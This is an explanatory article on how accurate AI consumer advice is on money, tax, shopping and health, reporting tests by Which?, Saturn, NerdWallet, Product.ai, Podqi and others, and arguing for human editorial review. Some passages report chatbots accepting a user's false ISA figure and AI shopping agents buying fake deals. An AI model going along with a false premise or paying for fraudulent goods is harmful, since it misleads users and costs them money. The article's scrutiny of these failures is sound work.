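# The accuracy of AI consumer advice and the case for human editorial review

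## What is AI consumer advice, and who checks it before a reader sees it?

AI consumer advice is practical guidance written by an AI system to help a person buy, save, claim, complain, travel or look after their health. It includes far more than legally regulated advice. Examples are a chatbot's answer about a delayed flight and a web guide to savings accounts that a publisher used AI to draft. A typical question, which has a short official answer, is how much a UK saver can put into individual savings accounts (ISAs) in a year. Interest and investment gains in these accounts are tax-free. The UK government's page *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)* gives the limit as £20,000 per tax year, which runs from 6 April to 5 April. Savers can put the whole sum into one account or split it across several, but at most £4,000 of it can go into a Lifetime ISA, which is meant for a first home or later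 life.

An AI system's answer to that question can reach the saver in two ways. The saver can type the question into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or into Google, which often shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview above its search results. No editor checks this direct answer before the saver reads it. Alternatively, a publisher can have an AI system draft a guide to ISAs, which a staff member reviews before the outlet publishes it under its own name for thousands of readers, as the US technology site CNET did with its money guides. The same AI system may write the text in both cases.

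Many people already use the direct route. Laughlin reported in *Can you trust AI?* that more than half of the 4,189 UK adults surveyed by the consumer group Which? in September 2025 said they used AI to search the web. About one in six always or often relied on it for financial advice, and one in five for medical advice. Google's AI Overviews alone had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to the company's *I/O 2026* (2026). Two months later, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, into a single search experience. AI Mode by then had over a billion monthly users of its own.

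### How a language model writes an answer

On either route, the writing comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns patterns from a great deal of text and writes by predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the process. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In training, the model completes sentences, at first almost at random. Each round of training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers it uses to compute predictions, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences. To answer a question, the model predicts a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. CSET's *The surprising power of next word prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this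 account as a good starting point but says the full story is more complex. After this initial training, developers train the model further to make its answers more useful and safer.

At this stage, the model produces the ISA limit from its parameters instead of looking it up. OpenAI says the pages used in training adjust these parameters, and the model keeps no copies of the pages. This works well for a figure like £20,000, which has been the limit since April 2017 and often appears next to the word "ISA" online. It is less reliable for a rule that few pages mention.

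There is also some randomness in the choice of words, because most sentences can continue in more than one sensible way. OpenAI notes that the same question may therefore get different answers. Checking the answer one saver got doesn't verify the answer another saver will get, whereas a published guide stays the same until somebody changes it.

### What retrieval adds

Consumer rules keep changing after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. In its 2025 Autumn Budget, the government announced that from April 2027 savers under 65 could put no more than £12,000 a year into cash ISAs, which work like ordinary savings accounts. In June 2026 it published a factsheet, *ISA reform 2027* (2026), on the rules meant to support the change. On 28 October, *Stocks and shares Isa cash interest tax cancelled in Autumn Budget 2026* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the chancellor had scrapped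 the cut and that the cash allowance would stay at £20,000. A model whose training text ended that summer would have learned about the £12,000 cap but not its cancellation.

Retrieval is the usual remedy. Before the model writes, the system runs a search, picks out web pages or documents that look relevant, and adds text from them to the model's input. The model still writes its answer word by word, but its predictions now depend on the fetched text as well, rather than on its training alone. The system can also attach links to the pages. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* describes web search as on by default for all ChatGPT's models.

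Google built AI Overviews around retrieval from the start. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the feature combines a customised version of Gemini, the company's LLM, with the ranking systems of ordinary search and the Knowledge Graph, Google's store of facts about people, places and things. AI Mode goes further by running several related searches at once and combining the results. For questions about money and health, Google requires stronger evidence that the supporting pages are reliable, and many of the answers include a suggestion to consult an expert or verify the information.

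An answer is therefore about as current as the pages behind it. The June factsheet is an official government document, the sort of page a ranking system ought to favour, but an answer that relied on it in November 2026 would have cited a rule that no longer existed. OpenAI points out that paywalls and publishers' settings can also block the search tool from reaching the right page. Even when the model has the right page in its input, it can get it wrong. Google acknowledges that its AI features may misinterpret web content or miss context.

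### False statements and missing conditions

A hallucination is false content that an AI system states as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", traces the problem partly to next-word prediction. Training text carries no labels that mark statements as true or false, so the model learns what fluent writing looks like. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a sentence with the wrong date reads as smoothly as one with the right date. Much consumer advice consists of similar facts, such as the £4,000 limit for a Lifetime ISA, which a model can't work out from patterns in language.

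Some people in the field use "hallucination" more narrowly. Google wrote in 2025 that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate in the way other LLM products might, because they show information that web results support. It treated misreading a page as a separate fault. That distinction helps engineers fix the system, but the broader sense is better for judging advice. A £12,000 cap is equally wrong for a saver whether the model made it up or took it from an old factsheet. If anything, the factsheet error is worse, because the link beside it makes the claim look checked.

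Advice can also mislead without containing a false sentence. An error of omission leaves out a condition, limit, deadline or warning that the reader needs. "You can split your £20,000 across different types of ISA" is true, but a saver who acts on it by paying £10,000 into a Lifetime ISA breaks the rules. Laughlin gives an example from broadband. Some UK customers whose connection is slower than promised can leave their contract without a penalty, but only if their provider has signed up to a voluntary code run by Ofcom, the communications regulator. A customer who hears about the right but not the code may cancel and then get a bill.

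Omissions are harder to identify than false statements because what an answer should include depends on who is asking. A saver who only wants a cash ISA, for example, doesn't need to know the Lifetime ISA limit. No answer can include every exception, so somebody has to judge what is essential for this reader, or for the likely readers of this guide.

### Who checks a direct answer

Google tested AI Overviews before launch with its human search quality raters, side-by-side comparisons and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It still uses human reviews and user feedback to refine them. This work improves the system in general, but nobody at Google reads the particular paragraph about ISAs before it appears on the saver's screen, because checking every answer would be impossible with billions of users.

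The saver is then the one left to check the answer. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and asks people to check anything important in more than one place. OpenAI advises users to treat ChatGPT as a first draft and not a final source. This is sound advice, but an editor normally checks a draft, and here the job falls to someone who asked the question because they did not know the answer. Following the links and comparing pages will expose many false statements. It is less likely to expose an omission, because a saver who has never heard of the Lifetime ISA limit has no reason to look for it.

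### What "reviewed" can mean

In editorial review, a person checks whether a text is accurate and fit to publish before it is published. Outlets that use AI often tell readers that this check took place but give little detail about it. A story in the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle, *Google’s AI Overviews Hits 2 Billion Users*, carries the label "Summary is AI-generated, newsroom-reviewed". Readers can't tell from the label whether an editor compared every figure with Google's announcement or only glanced at the summary for typing errors.

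At least four different jobs go by the name of review, and they find different things. Suppose an AI system produced this draft in November 2026:

> You can put up to £20,00 into ISAs each tax year. From April 2026, savers under 65 can pay no more than £12,000 of this into a cash ISA. You can divide your allowance between different types of ISA.

Copy-editing checks the language: spelling, grammar, punctuation, consistency and house style. A copy editor should spot "£20,00" at once. *Autumn Budget announces cancellation of 2027 ISA changes* (Hempsted, 2026), a MoneySuperMarket guide updated the day after the Budget news, contains this error but gives the figure correctly elsewhere. The copy editor has no particular reason to stop at the second sentence, which is clear and grammatical.

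Fact-checking means comparing each claim with a source. The second sentence fails this check, and its error is also taken from a real publication. In mid-2026, LITRG's *Individual savings accounts (ISAs)*, a guide from a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, dated the £12,000 cap to April 2026, a year before the government meant it to begin. Any writer could make that mistake, with or without AI, and only a comparison with the source would reveal it. The checker also needs the right source. One who opened the June factsheet would change 2026 to 2027 and approve a rule that the government had since dropped. The checker has to find the October news to see that the whole sentence should be cut.

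The third sentence would pass even a perfect fact-check because it is true, but it leaves out the £4,000 limit. Fact-checkers go through the claims on the page, so they won't find one that is missing. Catching the omission is the job of a subject expert, who knows ISAs well enough to compare the draft with what a saver should be told. But an expert may miss a typing error, or rely on memory for a figure that changed last month.

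Final sign-off is the decision to publish. The editor who signs off takes responsibility for the guide on the outlet's behalf, and may have read it closely or only confirmed that colleagues did. In a small newsroom, one person may do all four jobs in a single reading, under one deadline. An outlet could meet a policy that "a human reviews every article" this way, or with a sign-off alone.

### Catch rate, and two separate questions

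The measure of a reviewer's work is the catch rate: the share of the errors in a text that the reviewer finds and corrects. The draft above has three errors. A copy editor who fixes only the misprint has a catch rate of one in three, and a reviewer who also deletes the false cap reaches two in three. If a reviewer introduces no new mistakes,

errors in print = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate).

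The formula for a catch rate is simple, but the numbers are hard to get because someone must know how many errors the draft contained, including those the reviewer missed. The rate also means little without a description of the errors, because it counts them all equally. A reviewer can score well by catching misprints while missing the one sentence that costs a reader money.

An AI tool that retrieves web pages can also repeat errors that a reviewer missed in a published guide. If a publisher's ISA guide contains an unnoticed error, the tool may present it as a direct answer to someone who has never visited the publisher's site, with a link to the guide as support.

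The quality of a finished guide does not show how accurate the AI was on its own or how much the human reviewer contributed. If one publisher's AI drafts contain two errors each and its editors catch none, while another's contain ten and its editors catch eight, both publish guides with two errors. Yet only the second publisher's guides would get worse without editors, going from two errors to ten. To tell such cases apart, a researcher needs both the AI's draft and the published version. Tests of chatbots measure only the AI's accuracy, since no editor reviews a chatbot's direct answers.

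## How often do AI systems get money, tax and consumer-rights questions wrong?

Two of the larger tests of AI consumer advice produced very different results. In September 2025, Which? gave popular AI tools scores between 55% and 71%, which counted clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) found that only 43% of answers to financial questions passed its stricter test.

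### Two tests by Which?

In its 2025 test, Which? put 40 common questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity, an AI search tool. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. An AI Overview appeared for only 28 of the questions, so the test produced 228 answers. Which?'s experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, rated every answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, such as including a prominent warning to get medical advice.

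The overall score combines those ratings, so Perplexity's 71% doesn't mean that 29% of its answers were wrong. The individual answers are more informative than the totals, because an answer can earn marks for a clear layout while containing a mistake that costs the reader money.

Which? built a false figure into one question, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" when the limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the figure and gave advice on investing the full £25,000. A saver who followed that advice could have exceeded the limit by £5,000 and broken the rules of HMRC, the UK tax authority. Laughlin reports that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the mistake, and that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. Meta AI handled this question better than ChatGPT did, despite having the lowest overall score in the test.

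Every tool suggested that passengers are entitled to compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight only if the airline was at fault. In fact, an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and it may still owe money if it could reasonably have done more to get the passenger there on time. Someone who relied on these answers might drop a valid claim. Meta AI also got the timings and amounts wrong, while Copilot's answer overstated passengers' rights by promising a full refund in every case. Which? recommends trying two or three tools to get a range of answers. Doing so would have exposed the ISA error, but not the mistake about airline fault, which every tool made.

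The builder question is harder to mark than the ISA question because no official page settles it, so the mark depends more on the expert's judgement. Gemini advised a customer to withhold money after a bad job. Which?'s experts advise against this because it can leave the dispute in deadlock and may put the customer in breach of contract, which weakens any later legal case. Gemini also did not suggest getting legal advice before a small claims case.

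In a second test, published in 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions, all about money, chosen from popular search topics including pensions, mortgages, insurance and tax. A specialist in each subject marked the answers, with up to 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility.

| Tool | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Accuracy score, 2026 |
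|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

All five tools scored lower the second time, but the questions and criteria had changed too much for this to show a decline. Perplexity went from first place to joint last, so a shopper choosing a chatbot shouldn't rely on either ranking.

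Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample and that it had not seen the searches or the responses. The objection to the sample is fair for the ranking, since a two-point gap over 15 questions means very little. It is weaker against the errors, which occurred on some of the money topics people search for most.

OpenAI said its own testing with search on gave different results from those Which? described. In 2025, it had recommended selecting the search tool for consumer research. But some of the ChatGPT answers in the 2026 test linked to Reddit or cited US websites, so ChatGPT had apparently searched the web at least some of the time. Microsoft replied that Copilot was not meant to replace professional advice.

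Josh Wilson, the Which? journalist who ran the 2026 test, accepts that it was a snapshot and that another user could get different answers. Interviewed by Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?*, he argued that the errors still matter. So many people use the tools, he said, that the scope for harm would be enormous even if only one user in 10 or 20 got answers like these.

### Saturn's stricter test

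Saturn asked more questions. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that the company put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, and assessed more than 10,000 answers. Subjects included debt, student loans, pensions and inheritance tax. Saturn used all-pass grading, in which an answer failed if it omitted any required figure, rule, warning or deadline. A Saturn pass rate will therefore tend to be lower than a Which? score for answers of the same quality.

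Saturn also has an interest in the result. It sells AI tools to more than 750 financial advice firms, and its chief executive, Amal Jolly, used the findings to call for the UK's financial regulator to regulate AI. Which? has a similar interest, since it sells memberships that include its own money guidance. These interests don't affect whether an AI system misstated a pension rule, which anyone can check against official sources. The pass rate is harder to check because it depends on what Saturn decided a complete answer must include.

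The 43% pass rate is an average over 17 current models and excludes a retired one. The average was 54% on easy questions, which covered general financial literacy and needed no calculation. On hard questions, which had several parts and combined precise figures with interacting tax rules, the average was 12%. The best model, Anthropic's paid-for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning mode on, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% on hard questions. Paid-for models passed 51% of the time and free ones 37%.

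Gemini led the 2026 Which? table, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second from bottom in Saturn's test. It failed 73% of the time, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. Which? used a different marking scheme and may have tested a different version of Gemini.

Some of the mistakes could have been expensive. A pension tax error by Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model, could have left a saver with a £17,500 charge from HMRC. Another Claude answer included a made-up rule that would have let a graduate stop student loan repayments after moving abroad. A Gemini model gave a borrower incorrect advice that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score.

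Actuarial Post also lists advice to pay off the debts with the highest interest first. This saves the most interest and is sensible for somebody who is up to date with the rent, but it could lead to eviction for somebody who is behind, because rent and council tax have to come first. Tips for paying off debt were among the three best-scoring questions in Which?'s 2026 test, so debt advice can look safe or dangerous depending on the borrower the tester has in mind.

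### Simple facts and personal cases

Chatbots generally do best when a question has one well-documented answer. The other two top-scoring questions in the 2026 Which? test were how much the state pension is worth and how equity release works. Equity release lets older homeowners take money out of their homes. All five tools identified its two main types and pointed out the risks. Wilson told Rowe that it is much harder to answer which type would suit a particular homeowner, because that depends on age, savings and the value of the house.

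The personal finance site NerdWallet found a similar difference with US tax. Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes how three staff members each put the same seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, and the team graded the 63 transcripts. Three questions came from a practice quiz that the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), provides for would-be tax agents, and the chatbots got nearly all of these right.

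For the other four questions, the testers played invented taxpayers and revealed personal details only when the chatbot asked. Some answers misstated the standard deduction, the fixed sum taxpayers can subtract from their income, by nearly $3,000. Others gave the wrong state to file in. One wrongly ruled out any deduction for $10,000 of overtime pay. Woock thinks tax software or an accountant would catch most such errors before anyone filed a return. Bad advice on long-term tax planning is more dangerous, because it may go unnoticed for years.

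Working out a whole tax bill is harder still. Landymore's *Using AI to Do Your Taxes Is Likely to Backfire Spectacularly* reports on a New York Times test during the 2026 tax season. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok worked through practice cases from the tax service TaxSlayer and got the tax owed wrong by more than $2,000 on average. They began to improve only after the journalists told them where each piece of information belonged on the forms, which a typical taxpayer doesn't know.

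Chatbots can make large errors even in a single tax calculation. The Finance Buff, a US money blog, gave free chatbots a tax case involving Social Security benefits and told them to use only official IRS figures for 2026. The blog's own calculator gave a tax of about $1,640, while ChatGPT gave $325.

*TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test of earlier AI models built by the US software company Column Tax, counted a tax return as correct only if every line it checked matched exactly, because the IRS expects exact returns. It compared the models with conventional tax software, whose results set the 100% standard.

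Chatbots can get even simple questions wrong. Shibu (2026), in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, cites a Loyola University Chicago study in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two-thirds of the time. And three quiz questions are too few to show that chatbots know tax law in general. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested models on 115 questions from German tax-law exams, and most general-purpose open models, which anyone can download, scored below 25%. Consumers rarely ask anything that technical, though.

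AI advice on long-term saving and investing follows the same pattern. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) used requests for spending and investment advice that 1,000 adults had written in their own words. Each request went to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini, and the researchers compared the advice with the best choices in an economic model of a person's working life and retirement. A summary by MIT Sloan, the business school, describes the broad advice as consistent: save while working, invest heavily in diversified stock funds, and hold fewer stocks after 45. The chatbots handled shocks such as unemployment less well. They also let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them (buying and selling to restore the intended mix of investments). More detailed prompts improved the advice but still produced too little rebalancing.

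### Missing conditions outnumber invented rules

Saturn sorted its failed answers by type, and more than half were incomplete. Randall reports that 18.4% of failures lacked a figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in other ways. Invented rules made up 6.1%. Since 57% of all answers failed, invented rules were the recorded fault in about 3.5% of all answers (0.57 × 0.061), or roughly one in 29. "Wrong 57% of the time" therefore includes many incomplete answers in which every sentence may be true.

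All-pass grading inevitably exposes omissions, but testers who used other marking methods also found many. Which? repeatedly found incomplete advice in its 2025 test, especially on legal questions, where the tools often overlooked differences between the parts of the UK. When asked about slow broadband, ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed the condition about Ofcom's voluntary code. The omission became a false statement when AI Overviews and Meta AI said customers could leave any contract without a penalty.

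In the NerdWallet test, one chatbot failed to mention the 15 April tax filing deadline or the penalties for missing it, even though the tester had said they had never filed before.

Legal advice from chatbots has the same weakness. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) drew on attorneys with expertise in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury, who found problems in all three fields. The chatbots gave an incomplete picture of the user's options, the risks of each option, and the legal process. They also failed to ask for facts that a sound legal analysis needs. Injured people tend to mention only their broken bones, for example, so a good lawyer asks about the rest of their health. The attorneys rated some advice poor even though it described the law accurately, because it ignored irregularities in how the legal system currently works. A test that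 only checked facts would have missed this problem. These findings are expert judgements and don't give an error rate.

Chatbots do sometimes ask questions. When Which? asked in 2026 how much it could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked about salary, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity also asked about the deposit. They probably asked about salary because thousands of web pages explain that a mortgage depends on income, whereas it takes legal experience to suspect an injury that the client hasn't mentioned.

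### Old rules, foreign rules and paid services

Out-of-date rules caused only 2.3% of the failures in Saturn's test, but other testers also found answers based on them. In 2026, Which? found that Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT sent a user looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. One chatbot in the NerdWallet test presented an expired tax credit for a new electric car as still available.

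The tools did particularly badly on savings rates, which change faster than tax rules. When asked for the best rates on the market, ChatGPT named an account that did not exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three could not find the best ones. An answer can also go out of date after the test. Which? praised Copilot for a clear explanation of ISAs that mentioned an upcoming cut to the allowance, but Thomas reported that in October 2026 the chancellor cancelled the planned cut to the cash ISA limit.

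Other answers applied the wrong country's rules. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days. UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on the shorter period could leave out an illness the insurer expected them to declare. Wilson says the answers were much better when the question specified the UK, but users have to know to do this.

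In both tests, Which? also found links to services that could cost the user money. In 2025, ChatGPT and Perplexity answered a question about tax refunds with links to both the government's free service and firms known for high fees. In 2026, Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a sponsored link to a company that buys houses for cash, often for less than their market value. Which? had earlier criticised ordinary search engines for similar advertising.

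### Advice that changes from one request to the next

NerdWallet's testers used identical prompts and profiles to ask the chatbots for a tax software recommendation. One chatbot put FreeTaxUSA first for one tester and TurboTax first for another. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study that also found chatbots inconsistent on personal finance.

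*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined how users themselves can cause inconsistent advice. Before recommending how much of a client's savings to hold in stocks, an adviser normally asks how much risk the client is willing to take. People don't answer that question reliably. A national US survey asked the same people in 2007 and 2009, offering four possible answers, and 41% changed their answer.

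The researchers turned 800 of these households into profiles and gave each profile to seven AI models twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. Everything else, including age, income and wealth, stayed the same. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For a household with $100,000 to invest, that is $24,000 to $35,000 moved into or out of stocks because of one answer. Repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models' output explains little of the change.

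The audited models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are newer than the GPT and Gemini versions named in Saturn's results. But the audit measured the consistency of the advice, not its accuracy, so it can't show whether accuracy has improved since Saturn's test. Bakshi and colleagues also don't claim that AI models give worse advice than human advisers.

Some change in the advice is reasonable, since a person who really has become more cautious should hold fewer stocks. To estimate how much, the researchers used a standard formula for noisy measurements. It starts from the answer that a household's age, wealth and other facts would predict, then moves only part of the way towards the answer the person actually gave:

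estimated attitude = predicted answer + λ × (stated answer − predicted answer)

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, which the researchers measured as the correlation between people's first and second answers (0.47). R² is the share of the variation in answers that the household's facts explain (0.21). This makes λ about 0.33, so an adviser should give an unexpected answer about a third of full weight. Discounting answers this way would shrink the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

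The calculation assumes that noise caused the differences between the 2007 and 2009 answers, but the financial crisis came between them and must have changed some people's minds. The researchers therefore repeated the audit with 171 people who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The swings were about as large, averaging 11 to 18 points across everyone, compared with 10 to 16 for the survey households.

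The researchers also tried to make the advice more consistent. Warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable helped in some cases but pushed cautious clients towards a standard, moderate portfolio. Clients who had said they would take no risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking clients to confirm their answer worked much better. In a scripted test where the client then corrected a mistaken answer, the question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9. The advice still changed for clients who confirmed that they had meant their answer.

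## How often do they mislead shoppers, patients and travellers?

Chatbots give inconsistent shopping advice too. In September 2026 Product.ai, a US company that checks claims about products, published a test of the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each version 220 questions, five times each, about goods such as laptops, televisions, mattresses, sunscreen and robot vacuum cleaners, and got 8,794 answers, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). Product.ai found a repeatable factual conflict on 86% of the questions, such as contradictory prices, old products presented as current, or specifications on which the services disagreed.

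### "Wrong 86% of the time"

Cawley (2026) reported the result in *Study*, on the technology site Tech.co, under the headline claim that AI shopping assistants are wrong 86% of the time. But Product.ai's 86% is the share of questions with conflicting answers, and each question had about 40 answers (eight versions, five runs each). If seven versions give a laptop's correct weight and the eighth gives a wrong one, the question has a conflict even though most of the answers are right.

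Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two claims can be. Suppose each of the eight versions has a 78% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent of one another. Then

chance that at least one version is wrong = 1 − 0.78⁸ ≈ 0.86.

So versions that were right 78% of the time could still produce conflicts on 86% of the questions. This is an illustration, not an estimate of their accuracy, because real chatbots draw on many of the same web pages and tend to share mistakes. When every service gives the same wrong answer, as they did about airline compensation in the Which? test, there is no conflict.

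In Product.ai's price check, 85% of the 913 answers with a price the company could verify matched the current listing. The other 15%, about 137 answers, were wrong by a median of $300. Shoppers will usually see the real price before paying, so a wrong one may only waste their time, unless it has already put them off the better product. A wrong specification is more dangerous because the buyer may not discover it until the product arrives.

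Questions comparing two products produced conflicts 97% of the time, against 75% for simple factual questions. A comparison contains more details that can be wrong, so some of that gap would appear even if the chatbots were equally accurate per detail on both types of question.

Product.ai also measured how often each service made what it classed as a costly error. The rate was 14% for the paid version of Perplexity and 17% for paid ChatGPT. Claude's rate fell from 44% in the free version to 21% in the paid one, while Gemini's barely changed, from 56% to 54%. Gemini's free version also contradicted itself on the same question 29% of the time.

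Product.ai has a commercial reason to publicise such results. Its press release *Demand.io Becomes Product.ai, Launching Axiomatic Intelligence as the Truth Layer for Commerce* (2026) describes a business that earns affiliate commissions, which are payments from shops for the customers it sends them. The company also plans to sell verified product information to other AI systems. It therefore gains if shoppers and developers distrust ordinary chatbots. It also decided what would count as a conflict or a costly error. Perplexity's spokesperson rejected the criticism and said Perplexity leads the market in accuracy.

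### A correct price that isn't the best one

An AI answer can give a real price that is higher than the one a shopper would see first in ordinary search. PPC Land reports that the company Productrise compared Google's AI Mode with its ordinary search from 9 to 31 August 2026, using more than 100,000 results pages and AI Mode responses in the US and UK. When the same product appeared in both on the same day for the same query, the first price shown was 21.6% higher on average in AI Mode.

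Shoppers can find cheaper sellers with one click in both kinds of search, but Productrise argues that few will look for them when the main listing seems to be the recommended choice. According to Shopifreaks' *Google AI Mode shows products as more expensive than Google Shopping*, Google told the company that it had not verified the findings, that both kinds of search use the same product database, and that shoppers can easily click to see more. Google did not explain why the first price should be higher in AI Mode. Productrise counted only one block of free product listings in ordinary search, so its figure doesn't cover every price on the page.

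### Fake shops

AI chatbots sometimes direct shoppers to risky websites. In September 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset, and it published the results in November. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

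Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds and found risky sites in about 9% of them. Podqi counted every appearance of a risky site, even when the chatbot told the user to avoid it. Its definition covered shops posing as a known brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address may be harmless today, but a fraudster can later take it over and receive the shoppers a chatbot sends there.

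About 9% of all answers contained a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment, and only 9% warned the shopper away. The chatbots therefore recommended a risky site in roughly 5% of all answers (0.09 × 0.57).

ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its risky answers, compared with an average of 9%. If each service supplied about a third of the answers, Gemini and Perplexity together must have given warnings in only about 3% of theirs. So although Gemini users were less likely than ChatGPT users to see a risky shop, they may also have been less likely to get a warning when they did.

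Questions about international delivery and regional websites were much riskier than some others, leading to risky sites in 16% of answers. The chatbots sometimes invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity sent people looking for the clothing brand Stüssy to us-stussy.com, which it called "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". The real shop is at stussy.com. Risky sites turned up about twice as often for small brands as for well-known ones, so shoppers are in more danger with brands whose real address they are less likely to recognise.

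News reports give different totals for this test. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that more than 18% of answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website, twice the figure in Antipov's report. Its count is apparently broader. The rate of risky answers also fell from 12% to 7% between the two September rounds, so neither total reliably shows what a shopper would find today.

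Podqi sells brands protection against counterfeits, so a study showing that chatbots send customers to counterfeiters helps advertise its service. But outsiders can check its examples by looking up whether a web address belongs to Stüssy. The larger limitation is that Podqi wrote the questions itself and did not follow real purchases, so it could not measure how many people visited these shops or lost money. Google and OpenAI responded that they were still improving their accuracy and their protection against deceptive sites.

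Removing fake shops one at a time is slow, while scammers can use AI to build a convincing copy of a shop within hours. TechStory reports that, in a case involving the shoe brand Russell & Bromley, OpenAI said it had removed the fraudulent websites from its search index. The data company Spokeo had identified 65 shops imitating 60 brands by mid-November 2026.

These mistakes matter more when the AI system does the buying. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) describes the risk to the millions of Americans who let AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, make purchases. A person who follows a link can notice a strange address or a price that is too low, but an agent may pay before anybody looks. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on a test in which nine AI models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times.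 They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, although one model, Claude Opus, never did. The mistake is therefore avoidable, but shoppers need to know which model their agent uses.

The services' rankings also change depending on whether the task is describing a product or finding a safe place to buy it. Perplexity's paid version made the fewest costly errors in Product.ai's test, yet Perplexity named the most risky shops in Podqi's. Gemini had the opposite result.

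Bad shopping advice can also be physically dangerous. CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* describes how Meta AI recommended a portable cot that had failed the Australian consumer group's safety tests. The mattress was not firm enough, so a baby who rolled onto their side or front might suffocate. The retailer, Kmart, disputed the result and produced reports from other laboratories showing that its products passed safety standards. CHOICE tests cots against a voluntary standard that goes beyond the legal minimum, so the cot may well have been legal to sell, but most parents would want to know about the dispute before buying it.

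### A fifth of health answers "highly problematic"

*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), published in the Irish Times in June 2026, reported that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots in a test were "highly problematic". The figure comes from a BMJ Open study led by a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025, 16 months before the article appeared, and the companies have since released much more capable models.

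*AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a test in which each chatbot received ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, for a total of 250 answers. Two experts in each subject rated the answers as not problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. They rated 19.6% of the answers (49) highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic.

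The researchers based the questions on common health queries and on misinformation found online, but wrote them to push the chatbots towards bad advice. This kind of stress test can show where a system fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overestimated the share of problematic answers. A more accurate summary would have been "a fifth of answers to leading questions on subjects with a lot of misinformation".

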